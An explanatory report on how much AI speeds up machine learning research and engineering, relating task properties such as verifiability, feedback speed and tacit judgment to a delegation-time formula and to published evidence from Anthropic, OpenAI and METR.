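# Which properties of a machine learning task predict how much AI speeds it up

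## What is a speedup in machine learning work, and which task properties might predict it?

Machine learning (ML) is the practice of building programs by training them on data. ML work is the research and engineering behind such programs, from choosing questions and designing experiments to writing and running code, reading the results and reporting them. AI systems now do part of this work, mostly as agents, which are language models that act in steps with tools, for example by writing code, running it and reading the output. Their share varies a great deal between parts of the work. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's language model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff were merging into the company's codebase as of May. People still supplied the goals, and Anthropic reports that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to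 choose goals itself.

Several task properties might explain this unevenness: how easily someone can check the result, how soon feedback arrives, whether the instructions contain everything needed, how much similar work was in the AI system's training data, and how much the task depends on judgment that people cannot put into words. Each explanation implies something about how long a task should take with and without AI.

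### From a question to a written result

Suppose a researcher trains small language models and wonders whether deleting near-duplicate pages from the training text would make the models better at answering questions. The project to test this would follow a fairly standard course. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, breaks ML work into more than sixty tasks. It is modeled on the O\*NET database, which describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. Epoch AI groups the tasks into six stages, which the website Envisioning lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

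The researcher first decides whether the question is worth two weeks of her time and a share of the team's computers. She then designs the experiment by choosing the size of the models, a definition of "near-duplicate", a benchmark (a set of test questions with known answers) and a baseline, which here is the same model trained on the unfiltered text. She also plans to repeat each run several times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting state of training, because two otherwise identical runs rarely score the same. Next she builds the experiment by writing the filter, connecting it to the training code and writing a script that launches all the runs. The runs may take days, during which someone has to notice if a machine fails or if the loss, the error measure that training reduces, suddenly rises. In the analysis, she finds that the models trained on filtered text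 score 61.2% and the baseline 60.6%, and she has to judge whether the difference is a gain, luck or a bug in the filter. Finally she writes up the result or, more often, goes back to the design because the answer was unclear.

Researchers interviewed in 2024 for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described this same loop of hypotheses, experiments and results, and said that hypotheses came quickly while implementation took most of their time. The interviews predate current agents, but they suggest a partial explanation of the pattern, which is that coding agents help with the stage that took the most hours.

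Tasks within one stage also differ in how much the person in charge has already decided. Anthropic describes how this changes as its own employees gain experience. A new engineer receives a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button. A more experienced engineer receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and works out the method. Senior people choose which problems deserve work. "Write the filter to this definition" and "find out why the filtered models are worse at arithmetic" both involve code, but the first is a specified task, while the second is a goal that requires the engineer to work out a method.

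### Attention, elapsed time and output

Speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A 2x speedup halves the time, and a value below 1x is a slowdown. The result depends on whether time means human attention or elapsed time. Suppose the filter would take the researcher four hours to write. With AI, she spends twenty minutes briefing an agent and reading its work, and the agent runs for seven hours and forty minutes in between. Her speedup is 12x in human attention but 0.5x in elapsed time, because the filter takes eight hours to arrive. The delay won't bother her if the agent runs overnight, but it might bother colleagues who are waiting for the filter.

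Some published figures measure elapsed time, and others measure human attention. Anthropic describes an engineer who used Claude to investigate a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and who had a confirmed fix in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days of work. The two hours are elapsed time, and Anthropic doesn't report how much of it the engineer spent on the task. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures attention by counting the ten-minute windows of the working day in which a staff member typed at least one message to an agent. Each window counts once, even if several agents were running. This method takes little effort, but it can miss some of the time spent checking, because a person who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing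 registers no time.

The gain in output can differ from the speedup on individual tasks, because people change what they do when some tasks start to take less time. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests (proposed changes to code), each of which takes an hour. AI doubles her speed on pull requests, and she keeps the same split of hours, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. Her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two if she divides her time sensibly and knows how much AI helps with each task, a result that Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive in *Formal Uplift* for a person with a fixed budget of time. The gap between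 the two measures can be large. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick, such as a polished dashboard nobody would have built by hand. Such a task may have an enormous speedup but little value.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found the same gap, with a median self-reported change of 3x in speed but 1.4x to 2x in the value of the work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates how much faster coding speeds up research. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, then under a standard economic production function the researcher's output rises by a factor of 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8x. A laboratory's overall progress also depends on computing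 power, and with weights that Kwa takes from another analyst, the 2.8x becomes about 1.8x. He grants that AI-written code may be wordier than human code, in which case the 8x is too high. The ratio of times on a fixed task is the clearest of these measures for predicting which tasks AI speeds up, because it does not depend on what people do with the hours they save.

### Five proposed properties

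Verifiability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably one can tell whether a result is right. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a piece of training code and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Timing the code and running the checks shows how well the model did. An explanation of why a training method works is much harder to verify, because several experts may read it closely and still disagree.

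Feedback latency is the time between trying something and learning whether it worked. A bug in data-loading code often shows up within seconds of running it. It may take weeks of training to learn whether a new mixture of training text helps a very large model, even if the result is clear once it arrives.

A task has self-contained context when the supplied files and instructions contain everything needed to do it. Translating a documented function from one software library to another comes close. By contrast, deciding which of last year's abandoned experiments to revive depends on knowing why they were dropped, and those reasons are in old chat threads and people's memories.

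Coverage in training data matters because language models learn from existing text and code, which contain far more examples of some kinds of work than others. Many tutorials include the standard training loop for an image classifier, but none include code for an unannounced chip. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) expresses this idea as novelty, the fraction of a task's decisions for which the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. The preprint offers a simplified mathematical model and no new measurements of people at work.

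Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. Turning a folder of log files into a table needs almost none of it, but choosing the next research question needs a good deal, as does looking at an odd loss curve and suspecting the data before the settings. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the broader skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth doing and which results to trust.

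These properties tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. A task that is familiar, fully specified and quick to test should go fast whichever property matters, so tasks with only some of these properties are more informative. Liang gives two examples by crossing novelty with verifiability. A new algorithm that comes with a test suite is unfamiliar but easy to check, while a standard report is familiar but has to be checked by a person reading it.

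### The time it takes to delegate

A small model connects the properties to time. A person spends s minutes specifying a task for an agent. The agent makes an attempt, the person spends c minutes checking it, and if it is wrong the agent tries again. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The average number of attempts needed is then 1/p, which is two attempts at p = 0.5 and 1.25 at p = 0.8. Expected human time is therefore about s + c/p. If the task takes h minutes without AI,

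speedup in human attention = h / (s + c/p)

The agent's running time is absent because nobody has to sit and watch it.

The formula rests on two assumptions, and both fail in practice. The first is that attempts are independent. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same formula in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks from many occupations. They note that the chance of success probably rises after each try, because the professional adjusts the instructions. The chance can also drop to zero after a failed try. If an agent can always do half of a set of tasks and never the other half, the average p is 0.5, but a person who keeps retrying a task the agent can't do never finishes.

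The other assumption is that checks catch every error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other sends it unchecked after six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst has a speedup of 15x, but somebody will have to find the two wrong figures later. A measured speedup therefore means little unless the quality of the finished work is also known.

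Two examples with illustrative numbers show how much the speedup given by the formula can vary. In the first, a researcher wants a script that launches a sweep, a batch of training runs that differ in settings such as the learning rate. Writing it by hand takes h = 240 minutes. Describing it to the agent takes s = 10 minutes, and checking each attempt takes c = 10 minutes, since she can launch a tiny version and look at the output. The agent succeeds with probability p = 0.8. The expected human time is 10 + 10/0.8 = 22.5 minutes, a speedup of about 10.7x.

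In the second, she wants to know whether a gain like the 0.6 points in the duplicate-page project is real. This also takes 240 minutes by hand. Explaining the set-up, the history of the baseline and what would count as convincing takes s = 60. Checking the agent's verdict takes c = 150, since she has to go through most of the evidence again. With p = 0.5, expected human time is 60 + 150/0.5 = 360 minutes, a speedup of about 0.67x, which is a slowdown. Giving up after one failed attempt and doing the work by hand reduces this only to 330 minutes, or 0.73x. Delegation saves human time only if p exceeds c/(h − s). That threshold is about 4% for the script and about 83% for the verdict.

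Averages hide this contrast. The mean of the two speedups is about 5.7x, but the total time for both tasks falls from 480 to 382.5 minutes, a speedup of only 1.25x. Slow tasks account for most of the total time, so Lijo argues that anyone reporting a headline figure has to say which kind of average it is.

Patwardhan and colleagues put measured quantities into their version of the formula, leaving out s because every task came with its full context written out. Their experts reported taking an average of 404 minutes to do a task, and took 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt. They preferred the work of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, to a human expert's 39% of the time. Dividing the expert's time by GPT-5's own working time gives a speedup of 90x. Including reviews and repeated attempts lowers it to 1.39x, and for the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, it is 0.46x. Counting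 every lost comparison as a failed attempt is harsh, because when other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing work, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

Success rates get most of the attention in discussions of AI progress, but in the two illustrative tasks they are only part of the story:

| Change to one term | Speedup, sweep script | Speedup, small gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7x | 0.67x |
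| Specification time s halved | 13.7x | 0.73x |
| Checking time c halved | 14.8x | 1.14x |
| Every attempt succeeds (p = 1) | 12x | 1.14x |

Even an agent that never failed would give only a 1.14x speedup on the small gain, because the researcher would still have to explain the task and check the answer. Lijo states the general rule that time spent specifying, waiting and checking caps the speedup, however good the AI system is.

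Verifiability mainly reduces c. It can also raise p, because an agent that can run the tests itself will discard many bad attempts before a person sees them. It does little to reduce s because, as Liang points out, being able to recognise a correct answer does not help the agent work out which answer the person wants. Missing context raises s if the person supplies it and lowers p if she does not. Coverage in training data raises p. It also lowers s, because an agent that was trained on many similar tasks can guess what the instructions leave out. Dependence on tacit judgment worsens all three terms, because the person struggles to write down what she wants, the agent misses it more often, and only someone with the same experience can check the result.

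Feedback latency adds little to the attention a task requires if the person can work on something else while an experiment runs. It does increase elapsed time, because each failed attempt may add another wait.

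## Where has AI sped up machine learning work so far, and by how much?

Much of the public evidence comes from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. The companies mostly count outputs, such as lines of code, or ask staff to estimate their own gains. They rarely time the same task with and without AI, so few of their figures are speedups in the strict sense. Even so, it is fairly clear that AI generally writes most of the code and increasingly manages experiments while they run, but people still choose what to study.

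### Writing code

Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI rated engineering tasks as easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they predicted that near-term automation would focus on coding (Owen, 2024, *Automation of AI R&D*).

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into production. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its method of attributing lines to Claude has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person typed.

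The amount of code each engineer merges is a better measure of speed than Claude's share of the code, which could rise without anyone working faster if engineers stopped typing and spent the same hours on instructions and review. At Anthropic, lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, started to climb in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same essay, Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would include a year when output was already rising. Anthropic calls the 8x "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures only the quantity of code.

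If an engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged per day then. Engineers seem unlikely to type more code by hand than they did before agents existed, so a good part of that 20% is probably Claude's work or auto-generated code, as Anthropic suggests.

Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agree. A Claude model now reviews every proposed code change before it merges. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website. People also review code, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code to read. This review time is the checking time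 c in the delegation formula, and it is now a problem for the whole company.

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4x as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects that respondents would have worked on anyway, so it left out work such as the more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 to reduce one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought those fixes would have taken a person four years, and probably nobody would have started them.

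Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below 4x, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticized the framing and sample size of the company's staff surveys and pointed out a miscounted answer.

### Finishing longer tasks

Anthropic had a Claude model judge records of Claude Code sessions to measure how much help the agent needed, since the number of merged code changes doesn't show this. A session counted as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty. The hardest level was open-ended problems, where there is no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. The success rate on these problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage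 points in six months.

If these sessions behaved like the attempts in the delegation formula, a rise in the success rate p from 26% to 76% would cut the expected number of attempts from 3.8 to 1.3, and total checking time by about two-thirds. This large gain may be overstated, however. The judge belongs to the same family of models as the agent, and it could count a session as a success if the user overlooked a mistake. The success rate could also have risen partly because engineers learned which problems Claude handles well and delegated more of those. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term.

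OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has comparable data on the company's research staff. OpenAI used an AI classifier to group the tasks that researchers gave to agents by how long they would take a person, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

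This is consistent with Anthropic's 76%, because the companies define success differently. Anthropic does not count a session as a success if the agent needed correcting, while OpenAI counts a task that a researcher had to steer if it ended well. Neither company reports how many minutes people spent on steering, so OpenAI's count may not distinguish a task that needed one short message from one that needed an hour of joint debugging. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine. Those tasks are probably the hardest to check, so the published rates may describe work that is easier to verify.

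In the same publication, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements and is narrower than the name suggests. People still define the tasks and decide which ideas and results to pursue, and OpenAI acknowledges that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

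### Running experiments

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began tracking this in January 2025. The number has risen along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the company's computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, which would allow more experiments even if agents had not improved, and OpenAI does not try to separate the two causes.

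OpenAI sorted the text that agents produced into categories from Epoch AI's list of tasks to see what researchers use agents for. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. An agent that watches a run overnight frees the researcher from watching it, but it doesn't shorten the run unless it catches a failure that no one would otherwise have noticed until morning.

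OpenAI's evidence on technical help is more persuasive than a poll because it is based on what people did. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. The simplest explanation is that researchers now ask an agent first, though better infrastructure could explain part of the decline. Asking an agent first would shorten the wait for help, because agents answer at once, and leave colleagues with fewer questions to answer.

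In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour blocks of agent running time) for every workday of human labor. Before June, the ratio was below one. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output per day at OpenAI's public prices. Running time and spending are inputs and don't measure how much AI sped up the work, since an agent that works for eight hours on a failed attempt adds as much to the total as one that finishes the job in that time.

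CORE-Bench is the clearest public test of how well AI can rerun existing experiments. An AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The benchmark measures success rather than time saved, and it supplies ready-to-use materials, which new projects rarely have.

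### Reading results, designing experiments and choosing questions

There is less evidence for the stages that depend more on judgment. Some of the open-ended sessions in Anthropic's data involve diagnosis, such as finding out why training jobs crash, so the 76% includes some analysis. But a working fix shows that a diagnosis was right, and there is no such test for deciding what an unclear experiment means. Anthropic also compared Claude's suggested next steps with those of researchers whose sessions had gone off course. Its newest model at the time did better in 64% of cases, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly.

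Anthropic reports that Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, citing its test of speeding up a fixed piece of training code. It is less clear how much AI speeds up experiment design. In one AI safety project, agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models at production scale. The project shows that agents can design experiments toward a fixed, measurable goal, but it provides little evidence of how much time they save without one.

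Agents seem to do least in choosing what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output of OpenAI's agents in both January and August. That small share does not prove that AI contributes little to planning, because a short conversation could change a researcher's mind about a month of work, while a data pipeline takes thousands of lines however important it is. But OpenAI's account of who sets priorities also suggests that agents contribute little. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company has the capacity to pursue, so AI has added to the work of choosing.

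There are almost no published measurements of how much AI speeds up the last stage, communicating results. Agent use at OpenAI rose in every category, but OpenAI gives no estimate of how much time agents save on reports and presentations.

### How much of the work AI leads

Agent use and lines of code are hard to compare between stages, so Epoch AI proposed a common scale for rating individual tasks. Anthropic has adopted it, with the label AL for "automation level".

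| Level | How people and AI divide the task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People do everything, and AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for lookups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up |
| AL2 | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | AI collaborates by doing large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
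| AL4 | AI leads by completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that applies this scale to its own AI research and development. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, where a person still makes the decisions.

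The index has several limitations. Anthropic built it from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. Such records capture code better than judgments people make in conversation or in their heads. Epoch AI also calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective". The headline shares combine all kinds of work, so they don't show which stages account for the 26%.

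An automation level also doesn't directly measure time. A person may need a minute to approve the result of an AL4 task if a test suite checks it, or a day if she has to read through it.

### The pace of a whole company

If AI speeds up many tasks, a company that uses it should eventually build better models sooner. METR tested this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated how fast the models' benchmark scores were improving, rather than how much AI sped up any one task.

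METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's estimates run from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other laboratories (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

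METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but would not explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that share would put AI's own contribution at about 1.8x. Kwa's rough calculation from lines of code gave the same number, but the inputs are so uncertain that the match may be luck. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

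Staff estimates differ widely from this result. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because a gain for one person does not translate into the same gain for the company. The benchmark index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and METR acknowledges that it could overstate the real improvement. If AI helps most with such tasks, the index may rise faster than the models' usefulness on other work.

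Anthropic's estimates rose during the same months. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for AI assistance that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Its August risk report described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The unpublished version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document describing its tests and risks) put the speedup at 1.5x or more, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

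On November 10 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the filing bases this on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and not on its observations of the models it has now. In a system card dated a day earlier, Anthropic concludes with some uncertainty that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold. Anthropic has therefore not claimed that any released model doubled its pace. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

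### The evidence by stage

| Stage | Best evidence | Who measured it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | High-level planning is a minimal part of what agents produce, and people set priorities | OpenAI | Fairly far on who decides, less on AI's influence, since useful advice can be short |
| Design | Agents designed every experiment in one safety project with a fixed score | Anthropic | Not far, because it is one project and people had defined the problem |
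| Build | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code, and engineers merged 8x as many lines | Anthropic | Far for the share of code, but the 8x overstates the gain in productivity |
| Run | More experiments per person, more monitoring by agents and fewer requests for help | OpenAI | Moderately, because computing power grew at the same time |
| Analyze | Claude succeeded in 76% of open-ended sessions, some of which involved diagnosis | Anthropic | Not far, because a Claude model was the judge and the sessions mix several kinds of work |
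| Communicate | Agent use rose, as it did in every category | OpenAI | Very little, because usage does not show time saved |
| All stages together | Models improve about twice as fast on well-defined tasks | METR | Moderately for the direction, less for the size, because the range is wide and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |

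## Why does it matter how cheaply a result can be checked?

AI has advanced furthest in the parts of ML work where a program can check whether the result is right. A test suite can reject a faulty code change within seconds, and a script can detect that a training run has crashed, but no program can decide whether a research question is worth two weeks of someone's time. Easy automated checks could produce this pattern because AI companies use them to train models and because agents use them while they work.

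### Checks in training and checks in use

A check can serve as a reward signal in training, usually through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely. For a bug fix, the score can be whether the project's tests pass. Running the tests costs very little, so a company can repeat the cycle over a huge number of attempts. For a task such as judging a research proposal, a person or another model has to provide the score, which makes it more expensive or less reliable.

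When an agent is working on a task, it can run the check itself and doesn't need a person to tell it whether an attempt worked. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and an agent without a check hands over its first one. If the agent has a reliable check, it can make up to ten attempts and hand over the first that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts aren't independent, here or in the delegation formula, but an error message often narrows down what to try next. Retrying this way raises p, the formula's chance of success, without taking any of the person's time.

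### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned the training route into a general claim. He starts from tasks that take much longer to solve than to check, such as a Sudoku. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose, because he proposes no unit for either quantity. He does list five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

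1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

Three pieces of ML work meet these conditions to very different degrees: a kernel, a script that cleans training text, and a claim about why a new model scores better than the old one. A kernel is a small routine that performs a single numerical operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices.

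| Condition | Faster kernel | Data-cleaning script | Claim about why a model improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, the output must match a slow, trusted version within a small rounding error | Partly, because people disagree about which pages are junk | Often not, because experts read the same runs differently |
| Fast | Seconds | Seconds to run, but hours to read a sample of the output | Days or weeks, if the check needs new training runs |
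| Scalable | Yes | Yes for running it, no for reading the output | No, because computing power and expert time are both scarce |
| Low noise | Yes, if the tests include unusual inputs | Partly, because tests miss kinds of junk that nobody foresaw | No, because scores vary between random seeds and several explanations may fit |
| Continuous reward | Yes, the running time | Yes, if someone has labeled example pages | No agreed scale |

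Preparation can make the middle case easier to check. The researcher could label a few hundred pages by hand and then score every version of the script against those labels automatically. Wei recommends this kind of preparation and compares it to having the answer key for a math competition. The researcher spends more time specifying the correct answers and less time checking results. If labeling takes an hour and cuts each check from forty minutes to five, it saves time overall by the second attempt.

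Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them so far. But he also points out that benchmarks without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. This leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so we can't tell from this evidence whether models would have progressed more slowly on them.

### Faster training code

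Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small AI model comes close to meeting all five conditions. Anthropic fixes the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so Claude can rewrite the code, run it, time it and repeat. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

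These multiples measure how much faster the code runs, not how much time a person saves. Anthropic cautions that they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that people shouldn't expect the same gains in real training runs. Comparing the models with each other and with the human researcher is more informative because they all started from the same code.

Anthropic doesn't say how much attention its staff gave to each run. If a researcher needed fifteen minutes to start the agent and look over its work, and only wanted the 4x improvement, her speedup in attention would be 16x to 32x. This assumes the correctness checks already exist, as they do here. The test result fits Wei's claim well, but it can't isolate the effect of easy checking, because the task also comes with everything needed to do it, gives quick feedback and resembles a lot of published work on making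 code faster.

### Very large software tasks

A better test would compare the same models on tasks that differ in how easy they are to check. Ryan Greenblatt attempts a rough version of this in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. He compares 50% time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates this with its own suite of mostly software tasks.

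Greenblatt estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's suite. He had expected a gap of about 4x, and he considers a gap well above 100x plausible. Anthropic gives a METR horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Greenblatt had been using. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks, near the low end of his range of one month to several years. He thinks the horizon on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. By his estimates, the horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on this internal work.

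He attributes most of the gap to retrying. An agent writes a test suite and then improves its solution against the tests until its budget runs out. An early mistake does little damage because a failing test eventually exposes it. To separate the two routes, he ranks tasks in three groups: those an agent can check for itself, those a company can score in training but an agent can't check while working, and those hard to check in either setting. He believes performance drops most between the first two groups. If he is right, an agent's ability to check its own work matters more for long tasks than whether the company could train on a score.

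All of these are one researcher's estimates, based partly on his own demonstrations, whose exact tasks he doesn't disclose. He also believes that the horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter. In his trials, he gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, along with guidance that took him an hour or two to write and some reminders along the way. They produced what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. He also gave them an AI research problem that was easy to check but that other people had already worked on heavily, and they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. Easy checking lets an agent discard bad ideas, but these agents were poor at finding good ones and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

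Other properties may account for part of the 20x. One reader of the forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues in a reply that agents do well on the longest tasks mainly because the work is easy to split up and delegate. On this view, agents would do worse on a project that a large team of people with little background knowledge couldn't divide up, even if the result were easy to test.

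Greenblatt thinks only a small part of today's AI research and development clearly fits his easy category. Writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification fits, because the agent can compare it with a slow, correct version at small scale. Well-specified internal tools and some experiments with prompts also fit. He excludes speeding up a full-scale training run, since some changes alter how the model learns and only an expensive run would reveal the effect. He is unsure about building the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, because it is hard to tell whether one is any good.

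### Expensive, laborious and unclear checks

A result can be hard to check for at least three reasons. Some checks need a lot of computing, such as a full-scale training run that occupies a large share of a company's computers. Others need a person to read the work. Wei notes that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, in which case c is about equal to h and delegation saves no time. And sometimes people don't agree on what would settle the question, as often happens with explanations of why a training method works.

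AI will probably take over tasks whose results take a lot of computing or labor to check sooner than tasks whose results are unclear. If a check is demanding but decisive, a company can still use it to score attempts, only fewer of them. More computing power would help, and so would a small experiment that reliably predicts the result of a large one. Test cases or a reviewer that points to specific faults can make a laborious check quicker. These improvements don't help much with unclear results, because more runs won't settle a question if researchers disagree about what the runs would show.

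How hard a task is to check can also depend on who attempts it. The post *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models from the past three years to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade, and the task would have looked impossible to check. Later models improved steadily, which a verdict of "useful" or "not useful" would have hidden. This is only one task, but it suggests that some work now considered impossible to check may look checkable once AI systems produce better attempts.

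### Is checking easier than doing?

Hopes for delegating work to AI often rest on the belief that checking work is generally easier than doing it. Computer science gives this belief only limited support. Most experts believe that some problems in the class called NP take far longer to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so this doesn't show that checking is easier in general.

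Outside that class, a result can be harder to check than to produce. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as a single line that prints a word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. ML work has milder versions of this problem. Someone can write a text filter in an afternoon, but to confirm that it never deletes good text, a researcher would have to consider every page it might process. If the filter's author had a reason to hide its faults, they could put them where the researcher was least likely to look.

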